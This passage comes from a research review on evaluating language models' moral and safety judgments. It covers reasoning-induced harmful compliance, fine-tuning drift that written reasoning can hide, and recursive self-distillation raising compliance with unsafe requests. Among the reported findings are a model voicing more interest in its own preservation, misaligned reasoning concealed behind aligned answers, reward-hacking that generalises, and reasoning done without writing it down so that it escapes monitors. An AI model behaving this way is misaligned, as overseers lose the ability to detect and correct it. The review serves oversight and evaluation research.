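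Reasoning can make a model less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a game in which each of four players can contribute money to a shared pool or keep it. The model cooperated 96% of the time when it answered in a single step, but only 33% of the time when it reasoned for 15 steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. The prompt posed an economic decision rather than a moral question, so the result may reflect how the model analyzes games more than what it considers right.

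The clearest reason for concern comes from harmful requests. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave such requests to four Qwen3 models with reasoning off and on. They had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 5 and counted any answer scoring 3 or more as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
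| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |

The rate rose in every model and tripled in the largest. Yan and colleagues call this reasoning-induced misalignment. In the reasoning they examined, models often worked toward a thorough answer without taking into account that the request was harmful.

How reasoning is turned off may account for part of the difference. Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-4B, parts of the network associated with refusal focus on the empty reasoning block that the model receives when reasoning is off. The block may therefore encourage refusal, in which case the "off" condition is not a neutral baseline.

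Yan and colleagues use the same name for a separate result. They changed the weights of eight models by fine-tuning them on math problems. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 1 point on average after training on each of two easier datasets and by about 5 points after training on a harder one. When they replaced the reasoning in the training data with a copying task, the rate hardly changed, which suggests that learning to reason had a side effect on safety. Because this effect comes from training, it can't be added to the figures in the table or used to explain them, since those models' weights did not change.

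More reasoning can make other models' responses to harmful requests safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort of one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from low to high increased its share of safe responses from 72% to 92%. The model had to piece together the harmful intent of these requests, so extra reasoning may have helped it notice what was being asked.

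Reasoning therefore usually has a small effect on current models' moral verdicts, but the size and direction of the effect are inconsistent enough that a developer has to measure it for a particular model and type of question. Madur's verdicts flipped in fewer than one scenario in ten, with some of those flips probably due to chance, and Opus 5's stance hardly changed. Yet changing the same setting can raise or lower refusals by 15 points or more.

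### Reasoning over thousands of tokens

Most of these experiments compare no reasoning with a modest amount. The few that vary the budget more widely suggest that turning reasoning on often matters more than extending it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), four models answered non-moral questions that depend on a practical constraint. Turning on reasoning with a budget of 256 tokens raised a measure of bias by 0.52 to 0.57, but increasing the budget to as much as 16,384 tokens changed it by no more than 0.05. *ReasonLab* found a similar pattern in accuracy. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, while raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families.

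One exception involves a moral choice. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether models acting as agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. The share of animals that Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over fell from 8.3% with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens to 7.5% with 2,000 and 2.7% with 8,000. Someone who stopped testing at 2,000 tokens would have concluded that extra reasoning made almost no difference. The effect appeared only when the prompt told the model to act morally, and more reasoning did not change the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8. Raising the limit nearly eightfold also increased Haiku's total reasoning by only about 56%.

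Longer reasoning can also strengthen a worrying tendency. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested models with requested reasoning budgets from zero to several thousand tokens. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer. They observed this in one model, now several releases old, and describe it as a possible effect of longer reasoning.

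Their experiments also show that the result can depend on how the length is varied. In some tests they requested a particular reasoning budget. In others they let the model choose its own length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. On a simple counting task with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers when it chose the length, but there was no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Long answers may partly be a symptom of confusion, since a confused model tends to keep reasoning. On moral questions, a model might reason longest about the cases where it is most undecided. Setting the budget is therefore the better test of whether length itself changes a judgment.

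Very little is known about what happens to moral judgments when a model reasons for more than a few thousand tokens. Setting effort to maximum does not guarantee long reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of only 656 tokens at that setting in Huang's tests. Raising the limit to 50,000 would not help if the model still stopped at around 600. To study very long reasoning, researchers will probably need harder cases that take longer to work through, such as a dispute with pages of conflicting testimony.

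## Finding trained-in shifts that reasoning hides

Fine-tuning can shift a model's judgments while leaving the answers it gives after reasoning almost unchanged, as in the invented four-cell example. The most detailed evidence of this in practice comes from Kaplan, who trained a series of models on increasingly harmful advice and tested them with and without reasoning.

### Raising the harmful share

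The experiment extends Kaplan's comparison of two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one trained on correct medical advice and the other on harmful advice. Kaplan also trained copies on mixtures in which between 1% and 99% of the 6,000 answers were harmful. Each mixture included every harmful answer from the mixtures with a lower harmful share. Llama 3.1 8B went through the same training with 0%, 75%, 90% and 100% harmful answers. None of the training examples contained reasoning.

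Each copy then answered the self-interest questions and 240 medical questions that were not in its training data. In the table, drift is the difference, in percentage points, between a copy's self-interest score and that of the matched copy, which learned only correct advice. The last two columns give the share of medical answers that were harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, Qwen, reasoning on | Drift, Qwen, reasoning off | Drift, Llama | Harmful advice, Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice, Qwen, reasoning off |
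|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen appears almost unaffected by the harmful data until it makes up 90% of the training set. At 75%, the drift of −1.2 points is within the noise, as is the −2.3 from a second copy trained with a different random seed. With reasoning off, the drift grows steadily as the share of harmful data rises, much as it does in Llama.

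The copy at 75% would have passed a 5-point release limit in the earlier example, but its equivalence bound applied only to answers with reasoning on.

The gap in medical advice is just as wide, and the table understates it. In Kaplan's check, the judge model caught only 77% of answers already known to be harmful. If it missed the same proportion here, the copy at 75% gave harmful advice about 55% of the time with reasoning off.

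The other batteries show the same pattern. With reasoning off, acceptance of oversight fell by 10 to 20 points once the harmful share reached 75%, but Kaplan found no robust change at any share with reasoning on. Scores from a second judge, which rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 7, fell by 1.43 at a 75% harmful share with reasoning off and did not change with it on.

We are more confident that drift appears with reasoning on as the share of harmful data rises than that it starts at exactly 90%. All five copies trained on 90% or more harmful data lost between 9 and 14 points, but there was only one training run each at 90%, 95% and 99%. Kaplan also ran these copies on different servers from the matched copy, which could account for up to about 3 points of the loss.

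### The four cells with measured rates

The four-cell table from the start can now take real numbers. These are the shares of aligned answers to the self-interest questions.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct advice | A = 87.8% | B = 96.6% |
| Trained on harmful advice | C = 44.8% | D = 84.5% |

- The effect of the harmful training is C − A = −43.0 points with reasoning off and D − B = −12.1 with reasoning on.
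- The effect of reasoning is B − A = +8.8 points for the copy trained on correct advice and D − C = +39.7 for the copy trained on harmful advice.
- The interaction is −12.1 − (−43.0) = +30.9 points.

(Kaplan gives the first figure as −42.9, a difference due to rounding.) The two columns come from separate experiments, so differences between servers could also affect the reasoning effects. A 3-point error would matter for the +8.8 but hardly for the +39.7.

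Replacing the bottom row with the copy trained on 75% harmful advice gives C = 57.4% and D = 95.4%. The interaction is +29.2, almost the same as before. At 90% harmful, it is +27.4. Reasoning therefore removed between 27 and 31 points of drift in all three copies, while the drift with reasoning off grew from 30 points to 43. This could explain why drift seems to appear suddenly at 90% with reasoning on. The drift may have grown larger than the amount reasoning could remove, without the model crossing any threshold in training.

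The diagonal comparison is as misleading here as it was with the invented numbers. The aligned rate rises from 87.8% for the correct-advice copy answering directly to 95.4% for the 75% copy reasoning first.

### How much reasoning it takes

To find out how much reasoning was needed, Kaplan varied the reasoning budget.

| Reasoning budget, in tokens | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
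| Drift at 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Drift at 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
| Aligned answers, correct-advice copy | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful, a budget of 256 reasoning tokens removed almost four-fifths of the drift, and longer budgets removed little more. In 87% of those runs, the limit stopped the model before it had finished reasoning, so its answer could change without it reaching a conclusion. At 100% harmful, 256 tokens removed about half of the drift.

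This experiment also shows that the 30-point figure, the one quoted most often, is probably an overestimate. A budget of zero gives the model exactly the same prompt as switching reasoning off, yet the drift at 75% was −20.9 points here and −30.4 in the main experiment. A third run, for the filler test described below, gave −22.9, so the drift was large in all three runs.

Reasoning may also hide less of the drift than the main experiment suggested. When a model used all 8,000 of its tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. This rarely happened with the unmodified model, but the correct-advice copy ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and the fully harmful copy on 40%. In the budget experiment, Kaplan kept the answers from interrupted reasoning and could still detect a drift of about 4 points in the 75% harmful copy with a budget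 of 4,096 tokens. Answers from interrupted runs seemed to have drifted somewhat more than those from finished runs, although the intervals overlapped. Discarding the longest runs in the main experiment may therefore have removed some of the worst answers.

### Filler, internal readings and the written reasoning

Kaplan next tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. In place of the model's own reasoning, the prompt contained 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or the same sentence about thinking carefully, over and over. (An earlier attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto. Kaplan dropped it because most of the answers then turned out to be about the trip.)

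At 75% harmful, the drift was −22.9 points with nothing before the answer, about −15 with either filler, and −4.7 with the model's own reasoning. Filler removed a little under half as much drift as reasoning did. Reasoning clearly reduced drift more than filler at both 75% and 100% harmful. Filler's effect is much less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan added those comparisons after seeing the data.

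Kaplan also used published code to measure traits such as power-seeking from the model's activations. At harmful shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, Qwen's power-seeking reading shifted 20%, 49%, 71% and 94% as far as it did in the fully harmful copy. The self-interest drift with reasoning off reached 11%, 35%, 71% and 84% of its own full range. The exact match at the 75% share is partly luck, because copies trained with different seeds differed by 16% of the full shift.

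The internal reading and the behavior agree less closely on Llama. Kaplan describes both as near their full shift at 75% harmful, but the reading had reached 94% of its full shift and the self-interest drift only 61%.

These readings support the claim that training changed something in Qwen that its reasoned answers did not show, but they are not independent evidence of what the model "really" thinks. Kaplan took them from the prompt with reasoning off, before the model had written anything, so we would expect them to agree with its direct answers. Harmless fine-tuning also changes them.

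More worryingly, the model might have reasoned toward a self-interested choice and then written an acceptable answer to cover it up. To check, Kaplan had the judge model label the last 4,000 characters of the reasoning as well as the answer. For the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, the judge labeled 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers as aligned. Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

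In the fully harmful copy, the mismatch mostly went the other way. Aligned reasoning led to a misaligned answer in 22 of 335 replies, while the reverse happened in 5. The check is coarse because Kaplan had validated the judge on answers and not on reasoning, which often weighs both sides. But if cover-ups were common, we would expect many more than 6 cases.

### Why reasoning might hide the drift

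Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one could be true.

**The training data contained no reasoning.** Fine-tuning on plain questions and answers may mainly change how the model behaves when it answers directly. Its behavior after reasoning would still depend mostly on the developer's original training. This fits the filler result, since even a string of dots might put the model partly back into its reasoning mode. If so, drift appears at 90% because only then does the change carry over to answers given after reasoning.

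Writing out the considerations may lead the model to apply its original safety training to a newly learned inclination. This would explain why real reasoning works better than filler and why the reasoning is mostly aligned. Yan and colleagues also found evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. They started a model's reasoning with a sentence that committed it to a lazy approach, such as looking for simple confirmation without reconsidering. Across eight models, this raised the rate of harmful answers by about 10% on average, compared with a sentence that told the model to avoid that approach.

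The main evidence against this explanation is Ri, Panigrahi and Arora's study of four open reasoning models, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's activations at the first token of reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse a request. The classifier's accuracy was 76% to 88%, with refusals and compliance weighted equally, while the first token's text was almost useless as a predictor. They also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. The eight nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, so the remaining 80% of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

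Ri and colleagues conclude that these models deliberate about safety far less than their reasoning suggests. That makes it harder to believe that Qwen reasoned its way out of a bad inclination, and it fits Kaplan's finding that a short, unfinished passage was enough. The conclusion is less of a problem for the first explanation, because the prompt indicates which mode the model is in before it writes anything. But the two studies measured different things. Ri and colleagues tested released models on refusals, and a copy trained on harmful advice may have more to reconsider.

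Reasoning raised the correct-advice copy's aligned rate to 96.6%, and differences between models shrink near the top of a percentage scale. Kaplan is right that this ceiling can explain only part of the effect, but a rough calculation suggests that the part may be large.

With reasoning off, the odds of an aligned answer fell by a factor of 5.3, from 7.2 to 1 (87.8%) in the correct-advice copy to about 1.35 to 1 (57.4%) in the copy at 75% harmful. With reasoning on, the correct-advice copy had odds of about 28 to 1. If the ceiling were the whole explanation, these odds would have fallen by the same factor, to 5.3 to 1 (84%), a drift of about −12 points. Kaplan measured a drift of −1.2 points, and the 95% interval reached only to −3.2, so something else must also have reduced the drift.

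The same calculation gives a different result for the budget experiment, where Kaplan did not discard unfinished reasoning. With 4,096 tokens, it predicts a drift of −6 points at 75% harmful and −15 at 100%, close to the measured −4.4 and −16.9, so the ceiling could account for nearly all of the hiding at that budget. With 1,024 tokens, the ceiling again explains only part of the hiding, since the calculation predicts −9.5 at 75% harmful and the measured drift was −1.7. The calculation is not conclusive because it treats all questions as equally difficult, but it suggests that some of the "hidden" drift was still present in the reasoned answers, on questions too easy to reveal it.

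Kaplan also considered whether reasoning gives a model the chance to notice that it is being tested. The unmodified model and every medical copy mentioned a test in their written reasoning on 11% to 15% of the questions, so the harmful training did not make such mentions more common. Answers to questions that looked more like tests did not drift any more or less than other answers. These results are evidence against the idea but don't rule it out, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

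### An experiment to separate the explanations

Under the first explanation, the drift stays hidden because the training examples contained no reasoning, so adding reasoning to them should make it visible. A researcher could test this by training four copies of the model, two on correct answers and two on mostly harmful ones. In each pair, one copy would train on the answers alone and the other on the same answers with reasoning. Testing each copy with reasoning off and on gives eight conditions. The 75% mixture is the best choice for the harmful copies, because at that share the drift was large with reasoning off and barely visible with it on.

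If the copy trained on harmful answers with reasoning drifts in both modes, the missing reasoning was probably responsible. If its reasoned answers stay close to those of its matched copy, deliberation or the ceiling becomes the more likely explanation. To test for a ceiling, the researcher can use harder questions, on which the correct-advice copy gives the aligned answer about 85% of the time with reasoning on. Any drift the ceiling hid should then appear. To test deliberation, the researcher could replace the model's own reasoning with fillers ranging from meaningless text to relevant arguments, as Kaplan suggests.

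Deciding what the added reasoning should contain is difficult. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on two versions of math solutions edited by another model, one with reasoning that took lazy shortcuts and one with reasoning that avoided them. Neither version contained harmful content. The lazy version raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. The careful version lowered the rate in five of the eight, but the average still rose by about 2 points because one model got much worse. So if a model trained on harmful medical answers drifts more when reasoning is added, the cause could be the style of the reasoning rather than its presence.

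Dubiński and colleagues came close to running the experiment. They had Qwen3-32B give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented this as a game. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the answers, either with Qwen's reasoning or with the reasoning removed. They tested both versions with reasoning off and the same instruction in the prompt. The version trained with reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the version trained without it.

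The first explanation predicts this for direct answers, because training on reasoned examples should affect them less. But Dubiński and colleagues have another explanation. Qwen's reasoning often noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, so the model trained on that reasoning may have learned to treat the behavior as innocent. They turned reasoning off for the tests, so the results can't show whether the misalignment had moved into the reasoned answers.

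### When misalignment shows up with reasoning on

Two earlier studies seem to contradict Kaplan's results. Kaplan recounts that in the 2025 paper *Thought Crime*, James Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful medical advice with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning on. The model still gave misaligned answers. The reasoning before those answers often read like a harmless justification, and a model monitoring the reasoning missed the misalignment.

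This conflicts with Kaplan's findings less than it seems to. Chua and colleagues trained only on data that was entirely correct or entirely harmful, and Kaplan's model also drifted with reasoning on when all of its training data was harmful. Chua and colleagues did not test the same weights with reasoning off, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning was hiding some of the shift. Reasoning may also hide less in larger models than it did in Kaplan's, since they found much weaker effects in an 8-billion-parameter model than in the 32-billion-parameter one.

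In the second study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. According to Kaplan's summary, 40% to 80% of its misaligned responses had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, whereas Kaplan found that combination in fewer than 2% of replies. A test that scored only final answers would have missed those responses and underestimated the problem, even with reasoning on.

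A difference in training may explain the contrast. MacDiarmid's model reasoned throughout its training, while Kaplan's learned from answers alone. If training mainly affects the mode used during training, the damage should appear in the first model's reasoning and the second model's direct answers. Chua's result fits this explanation less well, because that model learned from direct answers and its reasoned answers became misaligned too. The training of MacDiarmid's and Kaplan's models also differed in many other ways, including the use of reinforcement learning.

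MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misalignment can also go unnoticed when a model is tested only in chat format. Dubiński and colleagues report that after further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model showed no misalignment on chat-style tests. On some tests in which it worked as an agent, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. All of these tests used reasoning, so checks other than switching reasoning off also matter. Kaplan's main test batteries were entirely in chat format and could have missed such a difference.

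### Testing both ways, and where that stops working

Kaplan advises testing every reasoning model with reasoning both off and on. A comparison with an earlier checkpoint therefore requires testing both checkpoints in both modes. Testing with reasoning off matters even for a product that normally reasons, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, and an unusual input can cut it short.

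Training changed the answers both with and without reasoning, by different amounts, and neither column is the model's true judgment. Kaplan's claim that the results with reasoning off are the ones that show what training did is therefore too strong. If a product always reasons at length, the reasoning-on column is the better guide to what its users will see, and the other column indicates what could happen if the reasoning failed. Direct answers aren't always worse, either. The Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests when they reasoned.

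Several details of Kaplan's results affect how to run the test:

- "Off" has to mean off. Since 256 tokens removed most of the drift at 75% harmful, a "low" or "minimal" setting is a poor substitute. If a provider offers nothing lower, the evaluator should say that the test could have missed a shift in direct answers.
- The suite should include questions on the training topic as well as unrelated ones. At 25% harmful, the self-interest drift with reasoning off was too small for 30 questions to detect, but 8% of the medical advice was already harmful.
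- The report should state what happened to runs that reached the token limit, and the number of such runs is useful in itself. A sharp rise shows that a model has changed, although Kaplan's correct-advice copy ran out of tokens almost as often as the harmful ones.
- Someone should read or score the reasoning as well as the answers, because of the pattern MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

The evidence for hidden drift is still narrow. Only one of Kaplan's two models can reason, it has nine billion parameters, and the full comparison covers only one training topic. When Kaplan trained both models on risky financial advice, Llama's self-interest score fell by 41 points, while Qwen's fell by a marginal 6 with reasoning on. That looks like the medical result, but Kaplan did not report Qwen's financial results with reasoning off, so it is unclear whether reasoning hid a larger shift or Qwen changed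 less.

A different problem is that newer models can work through difficult questions without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

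One of the tests measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Switching reasoning off in such a model removes the written text but perhaps not the reasoning. If unwritten reasoning can hide drift as written reasoning did in Qwen, both columns of the four-cell table could show no drift after harmful training. This is a conjecture, because AISI's result concerns mathematics rather than judgments. Researchers could test it by repeating Kaplan's series of harmful shares on a larger model and checking whether its internal readings and direct answers still rise together. If the readings rose while the direct answers stayed the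 same, switching reasoning off would not be enough to expose the drift in that model.

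## Checking a model that is trained on its own outputs

In the experiments so far, the two models being compared were usually one round of training apart. Developers also train models on their own answers over many rounds, and small shifts can build up. They have to decide whether to compare each new version with the previous one or with the model from before the first round.

Self-training is the general name for training a model on its own outputs. In a common form, a model answers many questions, a program picks out the correct answers, and the developer trains the model on those. In another form, self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has an extra cue in its prompt, such as a hint, an instruction or feedback on an answer. At each token of an answer, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. If this works, the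 model learns to behave without the cue as it did with it. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student then receives the cue and becomes the next teacher.

### Why round zero must be kept

Suppose each round lowers a model's share of aligned answers by 2 percentage points, and the developer's test detects only changes of 3 points or more. Ignoring noise, the results look like this:

| Round | Change from the previous round | Change from round zero |
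|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 10 | −2 | −20 |

Every comparison with the previous round passes, although the model has lost 20 points by the end. A comparison with round zero, the model before any self-training, fails in round 2.

Real tests have no such sharp cutoff. If 3 points is the minimum detectable drift at 80% power, the test will flag a true 2-point shift about 46% of the time. With a 2-point shift every round, the developer would probably see four or five alarms in ten rounds, each for a change small enough to dismiss. If the model drifts half a point per round, comparisons with the previous round raise an alarm about 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Comparing round ten with round zero would detect the 5-point total more than 99% of the time, provided the developer had kept the round-zero checkpoint.

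The developer must keep the round-zero model and test the model from every later round against it. Comparisons with the previous round are still useful for finding out when a shift happened.

### Harmless cues and harmful answers

The total can be far larger than 20 points. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, on their own answers to 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused the requests or answered them safely. The teacher's cue was a harmless phrase, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding these phrases to the original models' prompts did not make the models more compliant.

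The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, using 440 unsafe requests that did not include the 20 used in training. When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. When the student wrote the answers, the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same. Scores on grade-school math and instruction following held up, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

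In a more realistic version, another model played a friendly user who accepted refusals and gave only positive feedback. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. The user at first praised refusals, but its instructions also led it to praise harmful answers once they appeared. Compliance reached 64% when the user gave no feedback on answers and only stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations.

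Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, that the student learns this change, and that the next teacher adds another. Consistent with this, the trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of its answers. When they froze the teacher at round zero, so that it kept teaching the same 20 safe answers, compliance did not rise. This is good evidence that the recursion caused the problem.

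The headline figures are close to a worst case because, after discarding versions that produced too much nonsense, the researchers chose the epoch (one pass through the training prompts) with the highest harmfulness scores on a separate set of benchmark questions. They applied the same rule to the control cue, so it does not explain why the cues' effects differed so much. A developer who stopped training at another point could see a much smaller rise.

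The main runs also used only harmful prompts, which is an unusual way to train a model. Randomly generated benign prompts had no such effect in preliminary runs. The researchers had to search for benign prompts that were likely to push the model toward compliance. Training on those prompts raised compliance to 83% in Qwen3 and 70% in Phi-4. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by accident.

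They also used the same method in reverse to find the 20 benign prompts that seemed least likely to cause trouble. Training on these lowered Qwen3's compliance a little but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55%. Screening the prompts is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

### Models that set their own tasks

A model can also become less safe when it trains on useful work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. A program checks the solutions, and the model needs no outside data. The table compares four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training.

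| Starting model | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals of requests for malicious code | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| Base 14B | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Coder 7B | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Coder 14B | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 questions, so the 6-to-9-point declines are well outside sampling noise. Refusals fell much more, perhaps because the models had spent their training solving every coding task they were given. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Comparisons between neighboring checkpoints can miss such slow drift.

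To find the cause, they examined the 7B Coder model's generated data and found only ordinary coding problems, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, using plain supervised learning. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%. The original reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5%. They conclude that harmful data is an unlikely cause and that pressure to optimize for the task may be the main one.

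The first conclusion is well supported. The second needs another control, a run trained on the same amount of coding data written by people. Kaplan's copies trained on correct medical advice also refused less often, so some of the decline may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from training on the model's own outputs.

A brief round of safety training afterwards raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% at the start. Shao and colleagues call this a partial recovery, but the remaining gap is only 5 of 400 questions, which is too small to tell whether the recovery was incomplete.

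### Agents that change without new weights

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending emails or running code. Many agents also save notes, instructions and tools for later use, so their behavior can change while their weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from its earlier work, and its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another agent, in a simulated customer-service job, was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and was much less safe by round 60. The test had only 10 questions, but it shows that memory can change an agent's behavior suddenly, so an agent that passes one check could fail soon after.

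A frozen copy of the weights is not an adequate reference for an agent that changes without updating its weights. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) instead paired each changing agent with a twin that could not update itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user. During the first tasks, the changing agent could revise its operating instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the experiment. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents new tasks that tested safety. One of the changing agents, for example, had built a tool that hid private details only when asked, although it should have hidden them by default.

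The changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their twins failed none. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the changing agent failed and the twin did not. A fairer comparison counts every candidate task tried during the search. The changing agents failed 1,105 of these 3,435 tasks (32%), and the twins failed 833 (24%). Even this 8-point gap may be too large, since the search kept rewriting tasks to expose failures in the changing agents.

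The twin, a copy of the agent that receives no updates, is still useful because it shows which failures would have happened anyway. Running both agents at the same time also helps avoid mistaking changes in a hosted model for effects of the updates. The twin cannot identify which update caused a failure. Das and colleagues note that this would require a second agent that differs only in the suspect note or tool. Developers should therefore save the whole agent at round zero, including its instructions, memory and tools.

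### Setting a drift threshold

A developer running many rounds needs a rule for when to stop. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning that rule from examples. Its Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answer with its first one on meaning, vocabulary, format and the statistical spread of recent answers, then takes a weighted average of the four distances.

To set the weights and threshold, Sahoo and colleagues ran 18 tasks for three cycles each, which gave 54 observations. People labeled which answers had drifted substantially. The researchers chose the weights that best separated these answers from the rest, and the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of drifted answers that trigger an alarm. This threshold was 0.44, and the process stops if the index goes above it. Sahoo and colleagues measure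 drift from the initial model because comparisons between neighboring cycles can obscure long-term drift.

They then ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, math and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles. Quality improved by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on math and 3.8% on truthfulness, while the average index was between 0.32 and 0.354. They take this as evidence that the safeguards work.

The evidence is weak. The paper includes no runs of the same tasks without the safeguards, so it cannot show whether they prevented any drift. The model improved its answers through new prompts rather than changes to its weights, so the results may not apply to self-training. Many individual tasks could also exceed the 0.44 threshold even though the average is below it. On code, the average was 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which would put about one task in six over the threshold if the scores followed a bell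 curve. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

More fundamentally, vocabulary and format are a poor guide to changes in judgment. Replacing "this is acceptable" with "this is unacceptable" reverses the verdict but barely affects either, while a harmless rewrite can change both a lot. Calibrating a threshold on labeled examples is sensible, but both the labels and the measure should be about the judgment itself. Fifty-four observations are also very few for fitting four weights and a threshold.

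### The frozen model as an anchor

Developers also use a frozen model during training, to keep the new model from moving too far away. In reinforcement learning, they usually do this with a KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average over prompts and answers of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The new and frozen models give that answer probabilities π_new(y | x) and π_ref(y | x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π_new(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the new model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the frozen one.

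A small average can conceal a complete reversal on a rare question. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 raises a particular moral question. The frozen model refuses to help 99% of the time and the new one only 1% of the time. If refusing and helping are the only two answers, the divergence on that prompt is:

0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 4.5

If two models have a divergence of 4.5 on one prompt and agree on the other 999, their average divergence is only 0.0045. A question that never comes up in training adds nothing to the divergence penalty, however much the model's answer changes.

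The penalty also does not distinguish between good and bad changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty controls how far a model moves from the reference model but not in which direction.

Anchoring a model to its original version can nevertheless keep its answers from shifting on questions outside the training data. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful data in four subjects, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They added a KL penalty toward the original model, calculated only on the training examples. The penalty largely prevented misaligned answers to general questions, but it also made harmless tasks harder to learn when they required very different behavior. The protection may not last, because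 Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

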